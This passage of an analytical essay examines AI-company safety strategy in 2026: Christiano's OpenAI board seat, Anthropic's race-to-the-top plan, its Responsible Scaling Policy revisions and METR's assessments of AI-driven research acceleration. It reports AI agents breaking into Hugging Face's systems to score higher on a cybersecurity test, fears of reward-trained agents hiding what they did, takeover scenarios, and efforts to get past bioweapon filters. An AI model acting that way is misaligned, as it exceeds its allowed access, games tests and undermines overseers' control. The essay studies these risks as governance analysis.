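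Christiano (2026) explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thought AI might soon automate AI research, and that the resulting feedback could produce superintelligence within months. Developers were training AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He thought the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it "rises to the occasion".

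On paper, the committee can demand safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Nobody spelled out this power in 2017; it comes from commitments that OpenAI made to California's attorney general. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. The Foundation also appoints and can replace the company's directors.

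This power looks more usable than the one the board tried to use in 2023. Delaying a product is a smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, so employees have less reason to walk out over it. The committee could also point to a written promise to a state official. But Altman and most of the other directors sit on both boards, which makes it harder for the Foundation to oppose the company. Microsoft now owns more of the company than the Foundation does, and the 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI, which the early agreements had excluded. Critics of the appointment also pointed out that much of the danger comes before release, while a company is training a model or using it internally.

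Ngo objected to the appointment itself. He argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety community and that the remedy was to discuss the companies' conduct honestly, which he said Christiano had in effect committed not to do. Ngo wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". He resigned from Constellation, the research centre where he thought Christiano's views influenced strategy more than anything else did. Others noted that Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had not mentioned it publicly until a reader asked about it.

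One reply was that the field benefits from a division of labour, in which some careful people can give up speaking in public to influence a powerful organisation from within, while others can stay independent and speak freely. Somebody answered that it was crazy for people to have to choose between the two. The division also works only if enough respected people stay outside, and another participant, who often wondered what Christiano thought about events, struggled to name a substitute for him.

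Christiano continued to warn publicly about AI. On 10 November he opened the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series named after the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

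Six days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In September he had put the one-year risk at 4%. He thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. He also wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He spoke as a private citizen and not for the board.

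These statements count against a simple version of Ngo's objection, since a sitting director had publicly criticised his own company's security, but they don't settle a subtler version. Christiano criticised OpenAI together with a rival, and he did not say where his colleagues stood on a pause. Readers of his September statement understood that he was writing more softly than he would have as an outsider, but could not know what he had left out.

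Christiano's board seat may have helped him to be heard, because several headlines introduced him as an OpenAI board member. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, argued that the seat undercut his warning, but that doesn't follow if it lets him prevent some of the harm. However, the committee's written authority mentions halting releases, while he now wants the companies to halt a kind of research. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, so he still has to persuade people his committee may have no power to overrule.

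## Competing at the frontier to gain influence: Anthropic

Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board gave him a say in a company that other people ran. In 2021 Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues who had fallen out with OpenAI's executives founded a rival, Anthropic, to run themselves. The founders feared AI, but few people were better prepared to build it. Several of them had worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as its developers add data and computing power, and had then led the training of GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

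Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of their reasoning. They expected rapid progress to continue because developers kept spending more on computing power, which reliably produced better models. They might have preferred a transition to advanced AI that took centuries, but thought they had to prepare for the one they expected. They argued that some dangers might appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety methods worked only on large models. An organisation that put safety first therefore needed frontier models for its research. Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", since safety research could also hasten the release of dangerous technology.

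The other half of the case is about influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes safety methods that others can adopt and attracts the best staff with its responsible practices, which pushes its rivals to match them. The company also argues for sensible rules and shows the public the risks. When a recruit joins because of a good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". The mechanism is plausible, though he is describing his own success and gives no example.

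For the plan to work, Anthropic must reach the frontier, stay there, keep its founding aims while it competes, gain influence over rivals and governments, and use that influence to make AI safer. Amodei admits that the early steps work against the last one, because a leading company can do more to make others improve but also accelerates the field. The harm comes before the benefit. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it did not discuss the founders', funders' and employees' incentives to accelerate, or why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

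### Holding Claude back

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun offering Claude to customers, saying that it was no longer so far ahead of what the public could use.

This was a sacrifice, since the first company to release a good chatbot stood to win the customers and the fame. Amodei said in a 2023 podcast interview that Anthropic had been "relatively responsible" because it had not caused the previous winter's acceleration. But its restraint delayed the race by months at most. A company that declines to start a race still has to decide what to do when another company starts it. Amodei said in the same interview that Anthropic had afterwards done a lot to stay on the frontier.

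Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who shared its founders' fears about AI. One early investor later wrote that the founders could easily have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but did not want the profit motive to play a big part. He accepted that it was fair to criticise him for investing in a technology he feared. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour.

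### What supporters thought Anthropic had promised

Several supporters believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward. The essayist Gwern spoke with Amodei at some length in late October 2022 and came away thinking the company would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but sell only second-best ones, waiting for a rival to move first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor, understood that Amodei had made a commitment. According to Mikhail Samin, a persistent critic of the company, Nishad Singh also understood this. Singh was an executive at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that bought $500 million of Anthropic's shares.

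Much less was written down. Even critics who felt misled conceded that they knew of no public statement of the promise. In *Core views*, Anthropic committed to making "every effort" to avoid speeding up dangerous deployment, which leaves much to judgement. Amodei said in a podcast that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Gwern thought the pitch and the promise could both be sincere, since a company can be that far ahead without releasing its best model. Others doubted that anyone would raise billions of dollars on a plan to sell the second-best product.

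Whether Anthropic would stay behind the frontier became a practical question in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its competitors' models. Anthropic's defenders replied that Opus barely beat GPT-4, then a year old, and did worse than a newer version of GPT-4 on some tests. One employee wrote that before joining he had never got the impression that Anthropic would stay behind. He had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release things, and later as scaling only as fast as the company's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed. Other employees reportedly said that staying behind had been a priority in the early years but never a commitment.

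Most likely, Amodei described an intention, several influential listeners took it for a promise, and the company dropped that intention around the time ChatGPT was released without telling them. This is less serious than breaking a written pledge, but the misunderstanding helped Anthropic by reassuring investors and recruits who would have hesitated to join a race. Critics could find no public correction. People who relied on that reassurance have reason to ask for future assurances in writing.

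### At the front

The first step of the plan has worked. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position", ahead of OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers. Anthropic's revenue was $10 billion in 2025. In May 2026, the company disclosed annualized revenue of $47 billion (Quartz, 2026).

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October. According to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026), it priced them at $83 each on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion and raised about $81 billion. No company had raised as much in an initial public offering. CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the price briefly implied a value of more than $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

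Staying at the frontier is expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the share filing, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing because some customers had disliked Anthropic's recent models and been impressed by OpenAI's. So the second link has held for now, but it depends on growth that would be extraordinary in any other industry, and a company with bills that large will find it harder to slow down later.

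### Who decides what the company is for

The founders tried to protect their aims through Anthropic's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its stated purpose and the people it affects as well as its shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, which generally elects and can remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them.

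Critics doubt that the trust will make much difference. It was slow to fill its seats, and it chose directors such as Reed Hastings of Netflix, known for building a large business but with little visible record on catastrophic risk. An employee who defended the trust pointed out that the trustees see reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company releases it, and called the trust a backstop for when new people are in charge and the stakes are higher. Mowshowitz noted that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust therefore protects the founders' aims far better against investors than against the founders themselves. At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and the staff beat the board by threatening to leave, while Anthropic's founders and staff would only need to vote.

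Samin argues that Anthropic has already moved away from those aims. He points to a "pessimistic scenario" that the company described in 2023, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic wrote that its role would then be to "sound the alarm", and that it should act as though this scenario might be real until it had enough evidence to the contrary. Samin could find no account of what evidence would persuade its leaders, or of what they would do next. He also criticises the company's lobbying, the loosening of its scaling policy, and severance agreements that barred some former employees from criticising it or disclosing the ban.

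Ngo, a severe critic of AI companies, agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things but disliked Samin's conclusion that it is "untrustworthy". He wanted critics to name a standard, show where the company fell short of it, and allow that people who run laboratories sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Another reader answered that intentions matter little if the question is whether the company will keep its commitments when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Both points are fair. The complaint about the missing criteria is a good example of what Ngo asked for, because Anthropic wrote the standard itself and could meet it by publishing the criteria.

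Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, a training programme for researchers, argues that Anthropic's founders were already accelerating AI at OpenAI, where they published the scaling laws and built GPT-3, and that they then added another competitor. He grants that Anthropic has released models more carefully than OpenAI, but thinks "less reckless" is the wrong measure. He acknowledges that he skips many nuances and disregards the details of the company's safety research, because he thinks nobody can control such systems well enough. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong, and that he had written down in advance what would make him resign, including serious or wilful violations of the scaling policy. If Ellen is right that the problem has no solution, almost nothing Anthropic achieves could justify competing at the frontier,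 but his argument will not persuade readers who think the problem is hard and solvable.

### The dispute over military use

The most damaging test of Anthropic's aims came from the US government. Anthropic sold Claude to the Defense Department, and Ellen counts this sale as another departure from the company's origins. But Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Amodei refused.

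On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts in March. In a preliminary ruling on 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions, saying Anthropic was likely to show that they were illegal retaliation for its public stance. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a challenge under a different statute, declined to suspend the label while it considered the case.

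A sacrifice this large is better evidence of a company's aims than anything it publishes. The episode also supports part of the founding theory, because Anthropic could defy its government and still multiply its revenue that spring, which a small research institute dependent on public contracts could not have done. It is weaker evidence of influence, since the department did not accept the limits and OpenAI announced its own agreement with it within hours of the break. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement contained similar protections. If they don't hold in practice, the military only changed suppliers, but if they do, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to set a norm.

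### Asking everyone to slow down

In 2026 Anthropic began to use its position to influence the pace of frontier development as a whole. In June its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause that development. Clark told CNN it was like being in a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. In a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that the systems for checking this had not been built yet.

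That month Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the slowness of lawmakers to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he asked for binding rules under which the authorities would block or reverse the release of a model that failed high safety standards. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". He added that a slowdown was impossible anyway because Musk would never agree.

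The discussion changed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that developers might "have to pace" AI so that society could prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

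By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* had reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned because he thought his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. It counts in the company's favour that a senior employee could say this and keep his job. His assessment also makes the 2023 promise to sound the alarm look more urgent.

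*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI (recursive self-improvement). The other was Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did.

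Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). This is the clearest case of the race to the top working as Amodei describes it. The Hugging Face breach may also have contributed, since Altman had talked of pacing AI weeks before Amodei's essay. By November Anthropic had started work with embedded evaluators, and Amodei noted that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The administration was only partly receptive. In the week before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We can't pause", because China would not.

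Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This defence of going fast first and slowing down later is coherent, but it relies on the companies being able to slow down once they have reached full speed, when each has more to lose and some of the danger is already present.

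### The waiver and the lawsuit

Companies that agree to hold back their products risk breaking US competition law, which forbids rivals to conspire to restrain trade. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver from the government, and Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's. Whatever its merits, the case gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against the talks that the second step requires.

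People who want AI regulated also criticized the request for a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that the company asking for restraint was winning. A coordinated slowdown would tend to preserve its lead. Amodei had presented it as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His critics' suspicion is reasonable, but it is a reason to have governments set the pace rather than to keep the present one. In November Amodei moved in that direction by proposing legislation with required audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

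In Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic will host the evaluators even without such a law, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also found that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had given AI improving AI as his first reason for slowing down. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic cannot stop alone without handing the lead to someone less careful. They also mean that its influence on the pace of AI depends on the consent of the competitors and governments it set out to influence.

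Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Like the commitment to host evaluators, this promise doesn't depend on anyone else acting first, but it hasn't been tested yet.

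## Safety pledges meant to spread through the industry

A promise to stop is easier to check if the company has said in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic tried to set such conditions in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director, had developed and pitched the idea that year with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

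Under such a policy, a company first names a worrying capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It then lists the safeguards that a model with this capability would need. These might include filters against dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The company tests its models as they improve. If a model develops the capability before the safeguards are ready, the company pauses training or release until they are. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

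The pause gave the policy its force, but it had an exception that grew broader over time, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. It put this clause in a footnote, and many readers took the pause for a binding promise.

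### Anthropic's assessment of its own plan

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, it assessed the policy's original theory of change (Anthropic 2026). It had hoped that the policy would make its own staff build safeguards in time, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, create agreement about when AI had become dangerous, and eventually lead to coordination with governments on the hardest safeguards. Few organisations grade their own plans in public, and the admissions of failure should be taken seriously. But Anthropic was dropping the pause that day, so it had a reason to stress the failures that made a pause look pointless.

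The policy worked best inside the company. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this required many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the product cheaply, others had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold Claude on other platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, believes the company would not have managed this without something like the RSP. He is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort.

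One critic, in a comment on Karnofsky's post, doubted that it was much of a success. The critic thought that about ten hours of work would still get past any model's safeguards, which would hardly delay someone seriously trying to build a weapon. The critic admitted spending only about five hours on the question.

The results for security were more mixed. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders the same month it activated the safeguards. It reasoned that the danger at this level came mainly from many people getting round the filters rather than from a stolen model. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect. Karnofsky reports that staff had disagreed about whether the old wording covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He also worries that a few prominent measures,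 such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, drew attention away from ordinary security work.

Anthropic had expected that if a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company would have evidence to help persuade governments and competitors. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk.

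Any plan built on conditional promises has a serious problem. A company that stops when it can no longer prove its model is safe may be years away from being able to convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Other companies would then have little reason to stop.

The hope of coordinating with governments had largely failed too. Anthropic had known that no single company could implement some of the later safeguards alone, and had hoped that the world would clearly see the dangers by the time they were needed. In February 2026 it wrote that federal action had been slow and that politicians now cared more about competitiveness and growth, though California, New York and the European Union had begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks. Meanwhile, the time when the hardest safeguards would be needed was approaching. The research organisation RAND has defined security levels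 for protecting model weights, and it considers the highest level, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing them, "currently not possible".

### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

Anthropic says the race to the top went well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies later added similar classifiers against bioweapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks and write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

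These companies were also responding to the same events. Karnofsky recalls that hopes for strict regulation were near their peak when the first RSP came out. Well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had begun warning of catastrophe a few months earlier, Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety, and the White House was about to issue an executive order. A company that expected regulation had its own reasons to publish a framework. Karnofsky and METR were also promoting the idea, so rivals may have taken it from them rather than Anthropic. The classifiers are also weak evidence, because any company whose models passed the biology tests faced the same problem.

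Political pressure explains why companies published something, but not why so many chose the same design, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds. The design most likely came from Anthropic and METR. But the companies copied its less demanding parts more faithfully than the most demanding one. Chan found that most of the later policies were looser and that many never mentioned withdrawing a model. In September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators the same day Anthropic announced its own. That promise is better evidence of a race to the top than anything in the frameworks.

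Karnofsky used to think that companies would compete over the wording of their policies and that the wording would then improve their behaviour. He now expects a few companies with committed employees to do something good, and the others to feel pressure to match whatever outsiders can see. If he is right, it matters what outsiders can see. One promising development, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report.

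### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the language that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and stopped specifying safety levels for models well beyond the current ones. It had promised to protect the weights of more advanced models from state-backed thieves, but now only recommended this to the industry as a whole. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

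In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it would issue a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones, giving an overall judgement of the danger and its reasons for going ahead. It would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals with dates, and publicly grade its own progress towards them. Outside experts would have to review a Risk Report only if it covered extremely capable models and Anthropic had removed important information from the public version.

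Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision, still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. It will also hold back if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match their precautions. Neither condition is likely to be met in a close race among companies with uneven safeguards. Karnofsky himself describes these promises as a way to signal intentions, with little upside or downside.

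As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's old policy started from strict safeguards and let the company relax them if its competitors were careless. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors do so too or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same result, but under the old one Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception openly and defend it. Now it can keep the weaker safeguards without invoking an exception.

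### The dispute over a broken promise

Karnofsky took much of the responsibility for the change, which he had been pushing for since February 2025. He first argues that the RSP had three goals: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build a shared understanding of the risks. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". METR's original post on scaling policies had already included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead.

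Karnofsky also argues that rigid commitments had begun to harm safety work. Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years its models might well cross thresholds that called for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years. Staff could either gamble on long-shot projects or make gradual improvements and hope that the models would not cross the thresholds soon. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he would run faster by aiming for a personal best than by aiming for a world record.

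Most worryingly, he says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed the policy's higher thresholds. Finding that one had would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause alone, which would have badly hurt the company and, he thought, done the public little good. He doesn't believe that Anthropic judged its models unreasonably, but the incentive affected the tests that the policy depended on.

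Critics objected less to this reasoning than to what Anthropic had let people believe. The critic who doubted the classifiers reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. The subject usually came up because the critic thought Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push the frontier. Employees answered that the earlier promise had been vague, if it existed at all, but that the RSP was explicit and outsiders should hold the company to it. Some also said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not secure its models against state-backed hackers. The critic predicted that Anthropic would rewrite this security requirement before having to meet it, and says nearly every employee dismissed the prediction.

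Most of this is one person's memory of private conversations, but other evidence supports it. The critic cites a written exchange with Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. One of the employees who defended the company over Claude 3 Opus also described its strategy as scaling only as fast as the RSP allowed. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The critic exempts Karnofsky from the charge, calling his statements over the years clear and consistent.

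Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they fault it for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding, and they fear other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. They also say that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should push harder for regulation.

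Anthropic did not violate the wording of the policy, which it had always been free to revise. But its employees had cited the pause to answer people who doubted the company, and they could not have done so if they had described it as Karnofsky now does. This was also the second time people had heard a firmer promise than Anthropic thought it had made; the first was about staying behind the frontier. Karnofsky writes that he does not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, version 3.0 did little to make the world less safe, and people had been wrong to trust the pause.

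### AI that speeds up AI research

The new policy soon faced a test over its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which could bring every other danger closer. Anthropic's models cross this threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

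Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define and revised it in April and July 2026. In July it specified that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy came out in February. In a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

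In the next report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that it gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR used data in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

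METR also spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October, without payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Its main measurement, a combined index of test scores, gave a factor of 1.9, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

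Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That reason is legitimate, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

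Anthropic had just told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's findings as showing that it had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In an amended share filing later in November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

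Once a model met the threshold, Anthropic had to pursue certain goals, including unusual security projects and complete records of its AI development, and get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report covering such models. It did not have to pause. Under the old policy, by Karnofsky's account, crossing the equivalent threshold would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause alone unless the safeguards were ready.

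The episode partly supports his argument for the change. He had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once honesty no longer triggered a pause, and nine months later the company declared that a threshold had been met, shortly before it sold shares to the public. But in August it had told the public less than it told METR, even though an admission would not have triggered a pause then either. A company has other reasons to play down such a finding, which a gentler policy does not remove.

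Early evidence suggests that the roadmap can motivate staff. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company finished building an automated system for finding ways round its bioweapon filters. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, and Anthropic made the comparison itself.

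On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided to slow down after all. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

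Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the 14-day wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious.

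The delay served the same purposes as the pause Anthropic had once promised, so the company can hold back without a rule requiring it. Its share price rose, which suggests that a short delay need not frighten investors. But nobody outside the company can hold it to such decisions. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December, the version in force was still 3.4, from July, which requires neither the delay nor the 14-day wait.

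## Taking a job inside to change a company

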